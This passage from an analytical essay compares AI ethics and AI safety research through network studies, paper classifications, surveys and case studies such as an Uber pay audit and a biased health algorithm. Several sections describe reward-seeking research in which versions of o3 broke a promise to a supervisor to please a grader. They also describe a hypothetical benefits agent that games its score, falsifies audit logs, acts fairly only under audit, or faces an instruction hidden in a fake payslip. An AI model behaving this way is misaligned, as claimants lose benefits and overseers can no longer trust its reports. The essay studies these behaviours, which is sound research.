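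The 51 per cent figure warrants as much caution as the 83.1 per cent. A single keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, and the safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation". A fairness researcher who validates a method might count as mixed without having any interest in AI safety.

Homophily is also somewhat inflated, because co-authors share papers that are used to label them. There is no comparison with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language, whose specialists probably also write mostly with their own kind but aren't considered to be in a schism.

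### Brokers and distances

Researchers who have never written together may still be linked by a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, appear in 58.0 per cent of these chains. They concluded that exchange between the fields depends on a small number of brokers.

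Their own controls weaken this conclusion. In one, they kept the network unchanged but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, and the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the chains. A few people in this network have a great many co-authors, so most short chains pass through them, regardless of whom the chains connect. Only about 5 percentage points of the concentration are related to the divide between ethics and safety.

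They also report that connections between the fields collapse when the best-connected authors are removed. After they removed 100 people, the share of chains through the top 1 per cent fell to zero. The same happened in the controls, so this doesn't show that links between ethics and safety are especially fragile.

The distances between researchers are better evidence of a real gap. A chain of five steps or fewer connects 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. If the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, the figure would be 21.5 per cent. The network's general shape can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both cases.

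However, only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers are within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers. So, on average, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics. AI safety looks like a fairly close-knit community, while AI ethics looks like a number of scattered groups, which fits its origins in several professions.

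### Four ways of treating the other field

Counting co-authors misses people who read and criticise each other's work without publishing together, and those who only campaign together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore examined the papers themselves. For ethics, they used all 1,775 papers that FAccT and AIES had published since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conferences, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, from 35 laboratories and other groups, and from individual researchers.

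A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The score for engagement measures how directly the authors discuss the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. The score for integration measures how far they bring the concerns of both fields into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high, which produces four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
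|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

In radical confrontation, authors reject the other side's view of the problem. One ethics paper calls worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns". Coexisting authors use ideas from both fields without discussing where they conflict. Huang and colleagues, for example, tried to align a language model by asking members of the public to deliberate on how it should behave. Bridging authors address the disagreement and look for common ground, as Prunkl and Whittlestone did when they analysed the distinction between "near-term" and "long-term".

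Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers are disengaged, and only 59 bridge the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores don't distinguish refusal from irrelevance. A researcher testing whether a ranking algorithm is fair has no particular reason to mention AI systems that resist shutdown. The scoring is also strict, giving a safety paper that studies privacy the lowest mark for engagement unless its authors discuss what ethics researchers think. Most of the measured disengagement is probably ordinary specialisation.

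Ethics papers are more often confrontational, by 26 to 6, a statistically clear difference although few papers are involved. Safety papers more often bridge the two fields, by 38 to 21, but the evidence for this difference is weaker. The choice of sources may explain some of this. The ethics papers all come from two conferences, while the safety papers include work from policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, where researchers have more reason to write about how the fields fit together. Safety researchers may also publish their criticism on LessWrong, which neither team covered. The public quarrel rarely appears in the conference papers, where fewer than 1 in 60 ethics papers attack AI safety.

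### Where the fields meet

The two fields overlap most directly on human values. About 31 per cent of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and 25 per cent with using rewards to teach a model what people want, compared with about 10 per cent of disengaged papers for each topic. Bridging authors often apply a method from safety, such as training a model on human preferences, to a question from ethics, such as whose preferences should count. Confrontational authors discuss the same subject but doubt that anyone can combine the values of different groups into a single target.

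Governance is another shared concern, although ethics researchers mostly want to know who is liable for harm, and safety researchers how to keep systems reliable throughout their use. From the papers in the three rarer modes, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew five subjects on which they think the fields could do more together:

- Researchers on both sides doubt what tests of AI systems prove. Eriksson and colleagues, in ethics, found that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. In safety, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may only detect whether the sentence contains a "not".
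- Safeguards can interfere with each other. Weidinger and colleagues observed that methods for reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups.
- Safety researchers worry that criminals will misuse models that anyone can download, while ethics researchers worry about a few companies controlling the alternatives.
- AI systems that are safe on their own may collude, or all fail at once. Only six of the papers deal with this.
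- Public oversight could restrain competition between developers. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from safety discuss such oversight, but only one of the 21 from ethics.

The first of these is the most promising, since about three quarters of the papers on each side already discuss it. The second is the most practical, because an engineer who installs both kinds of safeguard has to deal with the conflict whether or not the two communities talk. Roytburg and Miller similarly propose a joint benchmark that would require a model to resist jailbreaking and treat different groups fairly at the same time.

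### Where they do not meet

Robustness means keeping a model reliable when its data are noisy or somebody attacks it. About 20 per cent of the disengaged papers offer methods for this, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers do. The pattern for fairness is similar but weaker. Authors who engage with the other field are more likely to mention discrimination as a risk, but less likely to offer a method for reducing it.

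The two fields still share some technical problems. Dozens of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled deal with what happens to a fair model when the population changes, which is a case of the distributional shift in *Concrete Problems*. Engineers can solve this problem without discussing how ethics relates to safety. A high score for engagement requires an argument about the other field, which engineers seldom write.

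Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year. The two sets of papers have become more similar, mainly because the wording of safety papers has become closer to that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of the change may come from AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike.

### How reliable the scores are

To test the language model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and only 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are not an independent test, because the researchers had seen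 the model's answers before revising their scores.

The sample also included only 100 of the more than 3,000 papers that the model had labelled disengaged, though it included all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rarer modes. If the model missed engagement in 1 per cent of the disengaged papers, that would add about 34 to the rarer modes, a large number compared with the 59 papers that bridge. A second model did the analysis behind the five proposed subjects, and nobody checked its labels independently. The general finding that few papers discuss the other field would hold despite many such errors, but the exact ratio between ethics and safety in the rarer modes is much less certain.

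### Safety research that has little to do with extinction

Both studies sort papers into two groups, but the earlier review *AI Safety for Everyone* gives a reason to doubt that the "safety" group represents work on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh divided the risks in the papers they reviewed into eight types. Papers that directly discuss existential risk make up only part of the smallest type, "undesirable behaviour". The words in the abstracts form four clusters: human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, the safe training of agents by trial and error, reliable classification, and defence against attacks. An engineer who keeps a classifier working on blurred images therefore counts as working on AI safety, but may be as far from Yudkowsky's concerns as from Crawford's.

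The review was the starting point for the safety papers in the 2026 study, where the same mixture is visible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied the label for poor modelling choices 282 times and the label for resistance to shutdown 34 times. Many of the "disengaged" safety papers are therefore probably disengaged from existential risk as well. The gap between these papers and AI ethics is weak evidence about the dispute over extinction, because their authors have taken no part in it.

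In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a Tech Policy Press article about the review, Kasirzadeh complains that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines engineers who are already repairing today's brittle systems. This is a fair criticism of how people use the word "safety". We can learn less from it about the researchers who study catastrophe, because the review left out much of their writing.

### Labour and weapons are almost missing

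These studies deal almost entirely with the distance between safety and fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied their label for bias in automated decisions 843 times, their label for job displacement, mass unemployment and unequal wages 15 times, and their label for managing and watching workers by algorithm 22 times. They have no category for autonomous weapons or arms control. The closest category, the use of AI to design biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, was applied 21 times.

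Roytburg and Miller's keywords include "job automation" and "labor rights" for ethics and "AI arms race" for safety, but a keyword search can't find papers published outside the venues it covers. Economists mostly publish in economics journals and working papers, and arms-control specialists write for law reviews and diplomats. The kind of cooperation that produced Frey and Osborne's Oxford study of automation would barely show up in either dataset. Nobody has yet counted papers to find out whether labour economists and arms-control lawyers are close to AI safety.

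### What AI researchers worry about

Surveys cover more subjects, and they include people who belong to neither community. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, gives the full results for the 3,718 answers, most of which she sorted by hand:

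| Biggest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers and policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The answers support AI ethics less than this conclusion suggests. Bias, the best-known subject in AI ethics, is only about one percentage point ahead of existential risk, and it falls behind if alignment and control are counted with existential risk. Most AI researchers seem to worry more about other things, chiefly what people will do with the technology. The question also asked for only one worry, so the answers don't show how seriously respondents take their second or third.

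Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These answers are compatible with each other and with the 3 per cent, since people can think a danger deserves attention without putting it first.

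Field found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Of all the experts, 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the theory behind Häggström's argument about shutdown. Field suggests that better explanations might therefore help. But people who find the worry implausible also have less reason to read about it, so their scepticism may explain their unfamiliarity. The sample was also small. Only 10 per cent of those he contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

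An older and much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), is often cited for the claim that experts fear catastrophe. By Field's account, roughly 40 per cent of its respondents saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. But 55 per cent of the 671 who answered another question attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that many of the questions start from an existential-risk perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. An open question about worries avoids this problem, but respondents are more likely to name whatever comes to mind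 first.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts the concerns of both communities on one scale. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise their ratings. The 272 participants rated 24 risks. They gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies continue as before, and weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0 per cent chance. Assuming practical countermeasures, they gave inequality and unemployment an 11 per cent chance, about the same as the 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

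The study sets a low threshold for "catastrophe", which covers a million deaths but also a financial loss of $100 billion. An economic crisis could cause such a loss without endangering humanity. Equal percentages may therefore represent very different harms, and the study doesn't show that unemployment is as dangerous as a loss of control. The weapons category is also broad, combining autonomous weapons with malware and engineered diseases.

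When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts on their Delphi panel to choose the three risks that concerned them most, no risk got more than 27 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. The panel isn't a random sample of the field, but the answers don't seem to show one camp concerned with present harms and another with future catastrophe.

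## What does each community accept as evidence?

Surveys show what researchers fear, but not whether those fears are justified. To find out, people in AI ethics mostly study harm that has already happened, while people in AI safety try to show how something could go wrong before it does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this contrast in the papers they compared. Many on both sides distrust existing tests of AI systems, but they disagree about what a better test would be.

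### How researchers build a case

Researchers in AI ethics usually start with a system already in use. In an audit, they obtain its decisions, with or without the owner's permission, and compare how different people fared. They may also ask for documents, such as a "datasheet" that records where the data came from or a "model card" that reports how well a model works for different groups. Interviews can reveal unrecorded harms, such as a claimant giving up halfway through a form. Researchers also draw on law and history to judge what they find, because a court may have ruled on a similar practice and an earlier scandal may suggest where to look.

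The systems that worry safety researchers often don't exist yet or haven't visibly misbehaved, so researchers can't start with past decisions. They begin with a threat model, an account of how a system might cause harm and why its overseers might fail to stop it. Then they look for parts of that account that they can test now. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers also train "model organisms", models with a deliberately implanted flaw, to study the flaw and check that their tests can detect it. For the parts they can't test, they rely on arguments about systems more capable than today's.

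Many of these tests simulate emergencies or dilemmas. Anthropic values them because they can reveal behaviour that seldom appears in ordinary testing, but admits that designing them involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". A team that tries enough scenarios will probably find one in which a model misbehaves, so it matters how many it tried.

### An audit of Uber's pay

Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare in the United Kingdom, most recently 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, using an algorithm to set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what passengers had paid, and Uber barred them from asking. In their FAccT paper *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) investigated what had changed.

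The researchers worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. British data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds about them, and 258 drivers shared theirs through the organisation, covering more than 1.5 million trips. The researchers also went to union meetings and asked a group of 15 drivers what to measure.

The drivers cared a lot about the time they spent waiting for the next job. Uber doesn't pay for this time, although an employment tribunal ruled that it counts as work. Between 2020 and 2024, the drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition of working time but only £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

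Uber had said that its average share was stable, and the mean did stay at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29 per cent. Uber took more than half of some fares, and it tended to take the largest share of the most expensive ones. Among the 114 drivers with records covering the year before and the year after the change, hourly pay fell for 93 and rose for 21.

Pay also became harder to predict from experience. A statistical model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, but one trained on 2022 trips failed completely for 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips worked again for 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

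Binns and colleagues couldn't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time and they had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Their 258 volunteers come from a workforce of about 100,000, and people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer. The records show what drivers were paid but not how the algorithm calculated it. This would matter to a court deciding whether the algorithm was at fault, but it hardly matters to a driver deciding whether to stay with Uber.

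### A test of whom a model tries to please

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers could therefore collect millions of past answers, as Binns and colleagues collected trips, and still be unable to tell them apart.

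Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They call something a belief if training has put it into the model and the model acts on it. The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers invented a world in which the grader wants one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. A language model wrote thousands of documents set in that world, including memos, news articles and academic papers.
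3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences were the other way round.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured the difference in behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* compares an early and a late version of OpenAI's model o3 from a single training run. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it can't finish its work without the tool. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished work and the leadership wanted honesty. When the preferences were reversed, it did so 9 per cent of the time, a gap of 78 percentage points in the grader's favour. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points.

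The reversal is essential. In a preliminary experiment without it, the documents described only one authority's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from them that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour therefore did not reveal whom it had been trained to please.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three model organisms, which they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one of these, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared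 with 33 in the original model.

The late version of o3 had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the figure of 87 per cent doesn't mean that the researchers had made it more dishonest. They had found that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite.

This version of o3 had no safety training, so its behaviour may differ from that of the model OpenAI released. Most of the tests were short programming tasks, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run. A model that shows no gap may not be reward-seeking, or it may have failed to learn what the documents said, so the method is better at detecting reward-seeking than at ruling it out. It also can't establish that reward-seeking would lead a more capable system to cause a catastrophe, and the case for that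 claim still depends on argument.

### An agent that decides benefit claims

Suppose an American state lets an AI agent decide claims for food assistance. The agent reads applications and payslips, requests missing documents, and approves or refuses each claim. According to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), states already use AI to process benefit documents, detect fraud and help with eligibility.

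Ethics researchers would look at earlier disasters. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Michigan's MiDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a humanitarian aid tool whose designers, because of such cases, let it put households in a queue but not reject them.

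To test the agent, the researchers could ask experienced caseworkers to decide a sample of its claims again. This might show that the agent wrongly refuses 2 per cent of eligible people who speak English at home and 6 per cent of those who don't. An average over all claimants could hide that difference. The researchers would also want to talk to people the agent had refused and people who never finished applying.

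Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a small scale in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*. They interviewed ten people who had been refused food assistance at least once, and let them try a chatbot that explains the rules. Participants expected to speak more openly to it than to a caseworker, because they would feel less watched. Jo and colleagues warned that this trust could be misplaced. Researchers can use interviews like these to find a problem that decision records would miss, but not to measure how common it is. All ten participants came from one Reddit forum and nine had a university or professional degree, so they were not typical claimants.

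Safety researchers would ask how the developer trained the agent. Perhaps its grader rewarded it for closing cases quickly and for decisions that nobody overturned. The agent could then score well by demanding a document that a claimant can't get and closing the case as incomplete. To test for this, the researchers could teach one copy that the grader rewards speed and the department wants accuracy, and teach another copy the reverse. They could also hide an instruction to approve the claim inside a fake payslip, or give the agent a chance to alter the log that auditors read.

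| | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | Decide real claims again, compare errors between groups, interview claimants | Change the agent's beliefs about its grader, attack it, give it chances to deceive |
| What counts as failure | Eligible people lose benefits, one group suffers more errors, or claimants can't challenge a refusal | The agent games its score, deceives its overseers or resists correction |
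| Who judges | Claimants, caseworkers, tribunals and courts | Developers and outside testers, often with the help of another AI model |

The failures also differ in frequency. If the agent decides a million claims a year and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them, it harms 20,000 people, and a random sample of 1,000 claims should contain about 20 wrongful refusals. If it falsifies its log in one claim out of 100,000, it does so ten times a year, and a sample of the same size has a 99 per cent chance of containing no example. Safety researchers therefore create situations in which the agent has an incentive to cheat, although these situations may not be realistic. They would take a single falsified log seriously even if every claimant had received the right amount, because the same tendency could be disastrous in a more powerful system.

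An agent could satisfy one community and not the other. Suppose the rules cut off anyone who misses an appointment, including people who were in hospital. An agent that applies those rules honestly and accepts correction would pass the safety tests, but ethics researchers would object to the result. Another agent might treat all groups equally only when it detects an audit. Its record would look good to the auditors, but a test of its beliefs would be more likely to expose it.

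Evidence about an AI system may never reach the people who judge it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American government's system for identifying children at risk, which drew on data about 3.9 million children. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. In the European Union, public bodies that use AI to decide who is eligible for essential benefits will have legal duties from 2 December 2027, including human oversight.

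### Does the system work at all?

Raji and colleagues argue that critics of AI too often assume it works. They sorted 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 into four types: attempting the impossible (such as inferring criminality from a person's face), engineering a system badly, releasing one that failed in real conditions, and exaggerating what a system could do. If a product doesn't work, they say, nobody needs to weigh its benefits against its harms, because it shouldn't be on the market. They consider it premature to worry about losing control of AI, since this presumes that developers can already make a system carry out any objective they clearly state.

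That describes the worry poorly. Alignment researchers are concerned because developers can't reliably make a system pursue the objective they intend, and o3's broken promises are an example. Misalignment could even count as another way a product fails to work. Evidence from 2021 is also a weak guide to what AI can do now.

The objection is still a good one against many deployed products. A more capable model can't read criminality from a face either, because the face doesn't contain the information. However, Raji and colleagues selected cases where the technology had failed, so their collection can't show what proportion of AI products fail.

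They make the same complaint about research on fairness. Auditors of hiring software often check whether it selects each group at a rate at least 80 per cent of that of the group selected most often, but they rarely check whether it selects good workers. A benefits agent that refused half of all claims at random would pass this check, because it would approve claims from each group at about the same rate.

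Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe applied a similar criticism to the best-known agenda in AI safety, in which Amodei and colleagues had illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe examined real incidents instead. They concluded that the vocabulary of AI safety covers a range of failures, but that a fuller explanation has to include people and institutions. For example, if a state dismisses the staff who hear appeals when it introduces an AI agent to handle benefits, the dismissals may do more harm than any flaw in the agent, yet they fit none of the five problems.

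### Who sets the terms and who checks the work

*AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, argues that technical work alone is inadequate, and that no group of experts should decide by itself which risks count and whose values AI should follow. The argument is most convincing when the choice is about values. For example, an AI agent that processes benefit claims can miss fewer eligible people if it accepts more false claims, and the public has a right to a say in that trade-off. Whether the agent falsifies its logs is a question of fact, which a vote cannot settle, although the public could still influence which questions researchers investigate first.

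*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes overlapping communities, shaped by effective altruism and longtermism, whose members both build the safety field and produce its knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, which could make shared assumptions hard to notice. Someone who discovers the subject on a forum and then gets a fellowship may learn which risks matter from the people who will later judge their research.

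Safety researchers often publish new work as preprints and blog posts instead of waiting for peer review. Højmark and colleagues published theirs as a paper, a post on OpenAI's research blog and a post on LessWrong. A LessWrong reader asked whether the method works only because companies don't yet use it in training, so models have had no reason to distrust the documents it uses. The researchers acknowledge a similar limitation. Safety researchers also develop threat models in blog posts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, for example, argues that motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

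Open discussion is quick and can be demanding, but it doesn't replace independent replication. Outsiders can't repeat the o3 study unless OpenAI gives them the same unreleased versions. Binns and colleagues put their code and data online, so anyone can check the calculations. Redwood's two models gave Højmark and colleagues a partly independent check, although Redwood belongs to the same research community. Much of the difference in openness arises because drivers had a legal right to their trip records, while nobody outside OpenAI has a right to see its training runs.

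### Too vague, or too late

Engineers complain that AI ethics researchers may call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what anyone should change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this complaint the "scoping argument". It is often true of general statements of principle but less true of audits. Uber could respond to the audit by Binns and colleagues, for instance, by showing drivers the full fare and its own share for every trip.

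Some recommendations are also meant for people with authority that engineers lack, such as a tribunal that can decide waiting time counts as work. Still, anyone who asks for a "just" benefits agent has to say which errors it should avoid and how many errors of other kinds are acceptable in return. Otherwise the developer will make these choices without telling anyone.

A more serious complaint is that evidence of harm can come too late. A court case over MiDAS ended with $20 million for the people affected, years after the harm. After an extinction, there would be nobody to compensate and nobody to carry out an audit. If the worst outcomes are irreversible, some research has to come before the evidence of harm, which is the core of Bostrom's argument for early work on alignment.

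People in AI ethics also recommend assessing a system's likely effects before anyone uses it, and they use known failures to decide what to look for. Safety researchers have fewer precedents, so they run a greater risk of holding a theory that no evidence could disprove. They may take a model's bad behaviour as proof of the danger, and suspect that a model that behaves well is hiding something. Højmark and colleagues partly avoided this problem by making a prediction that would have failed if the grader's influence had stayed the same during training. Such a prediction deserves more weight than a theory that fits every result, but it tests only one step on the way to a catastrophe.

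### Combining the methods

Sociotechnical evaluation is the main attempt to bring these methods together. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) distinguish three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. According to Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (2026), they argue that most existing evaluation deals with the first layer. For the benefits agent, the second layer would include whether caseworkers notice its mistakes. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, as long as the chatbots were accurate. The third layer would include whether fewer eligible people apply once they have to deal with a machine.

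Galdón-Clavell, who works for an auditing firm, examined a whole hiring process at Barcelona's public employment agency. She analysed about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies, and followed seven stages from the employer's request to the final shortlist. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79 per cent of the men's rate. Agency staff chose the search terms and picked candidates from the results, so a test of the software alone would have missed much of the process.

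The audit was limited because the supplier didn't reveal how its software ranked candidates, even to the agency. The records also contained no information on skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell whether equally qualified women were losing out.

A legal duty to audit may not help much. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but not of the process around them. Galdón-Clavell cites Wright and colleagues, who found that only 5 per cent of the employers covered had published a report, and that 96 per cent of the published audits showed passing results. Employers with bad results may have chosen not to publish them.

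Some proposals for auditing AI companies now include methods familiar from AI ethics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists attendance at company meetings and complaints from users as possible sources, alongside system logs and direct access to models. For *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026), researchers asked social workers to help define test situations for a chatbot the social workers use in their jobs. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) treats products that don't work as advertised as a risk of general-purpose AI, which is close to Raji and colleagues' point.

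The same team could therefore attack the benefits agent, watch caseworkers use it and follow what happens to claimants. The two communities' timing is harder to combine, because effects on society appear only after many people have used a system, while safety researchers want an answer before its release. The state could let the agent decide a few hundred claims, with a caseworker reviewing each one, before giving it more. This would work well for mistakes that start small and officials can reverse, but it would give much less reassurance about an agent that behaves well only while people check its work.

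## Is algorithmic bias the same problem as misalignment?

Algorithmic bias and reward-seeking may be versions of the same fault. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* switches off its vision because its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess. A lender's model may refuse reliable borrowers because its designers trained it to copy past decisions, some of which were prejudiced. Each system optimises the proxy its designers specified instead of the outcome they wanted. If all algorithmic bias worked like this, people in AI ethics and AI safety would be studying the same problem at different scales.

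### A health programme that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of them using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Outsiders rarely learn what a commercial algorithm is designed to predict, but these researchers could see its inputs, scores and target.

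The hospital automatically put forward for help anyone whose risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. They also had more severe diabetes, anaemia and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

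The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs in the coming year, which are easy to find in insurance claims. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of doctors, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Because of this gap, the algorithm understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients' even though it predicted costs accurately. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so anyone who checked the algorithm only against costs would have found little wrong.

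Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients whom each one placed in the top 3 per cent:

| Target | Black patients, as a share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
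| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also found more of the illness but fewer of the most expensive patients.

People often quote a larger rise from the same study, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but it comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. They used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, so 26.7 per cent is probably a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

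The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined cost with health cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Doctors had done little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

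### How far the comparison goes

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective captures what developers want. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model's own goal matches that objective. The health algorithm is a clear failure of outer alignment. It is no help in understanding inner alignment, because it had no goal of its own and only turned a list of insurance claims into a number.

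The health algorithm also couldn't make its target easier to hit, as the cleaning robot does. A more capable robot might find subtler tricks, whereas a more capable version of the algorithm would have predicted costs more precisely and remained about as biased. The algorithm was also simple to repair, because the manufacturer could change the target once it knew about the problem. The software did nothing to prevent that change, unlike the systems safety researchers fear most.

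The algorithm may not even have failed its owners. Its stated purpose was to find patients with complex needs, but Obermeyer and colleagues grant that the programme existed partly to save money, which made cost a reasonable thing to predict. If an insurer mainly wanted savings, the algorithm did roughly what its owner wanted and was in that sense aligned, but it was still unjust to the sick Black patients who lost out.

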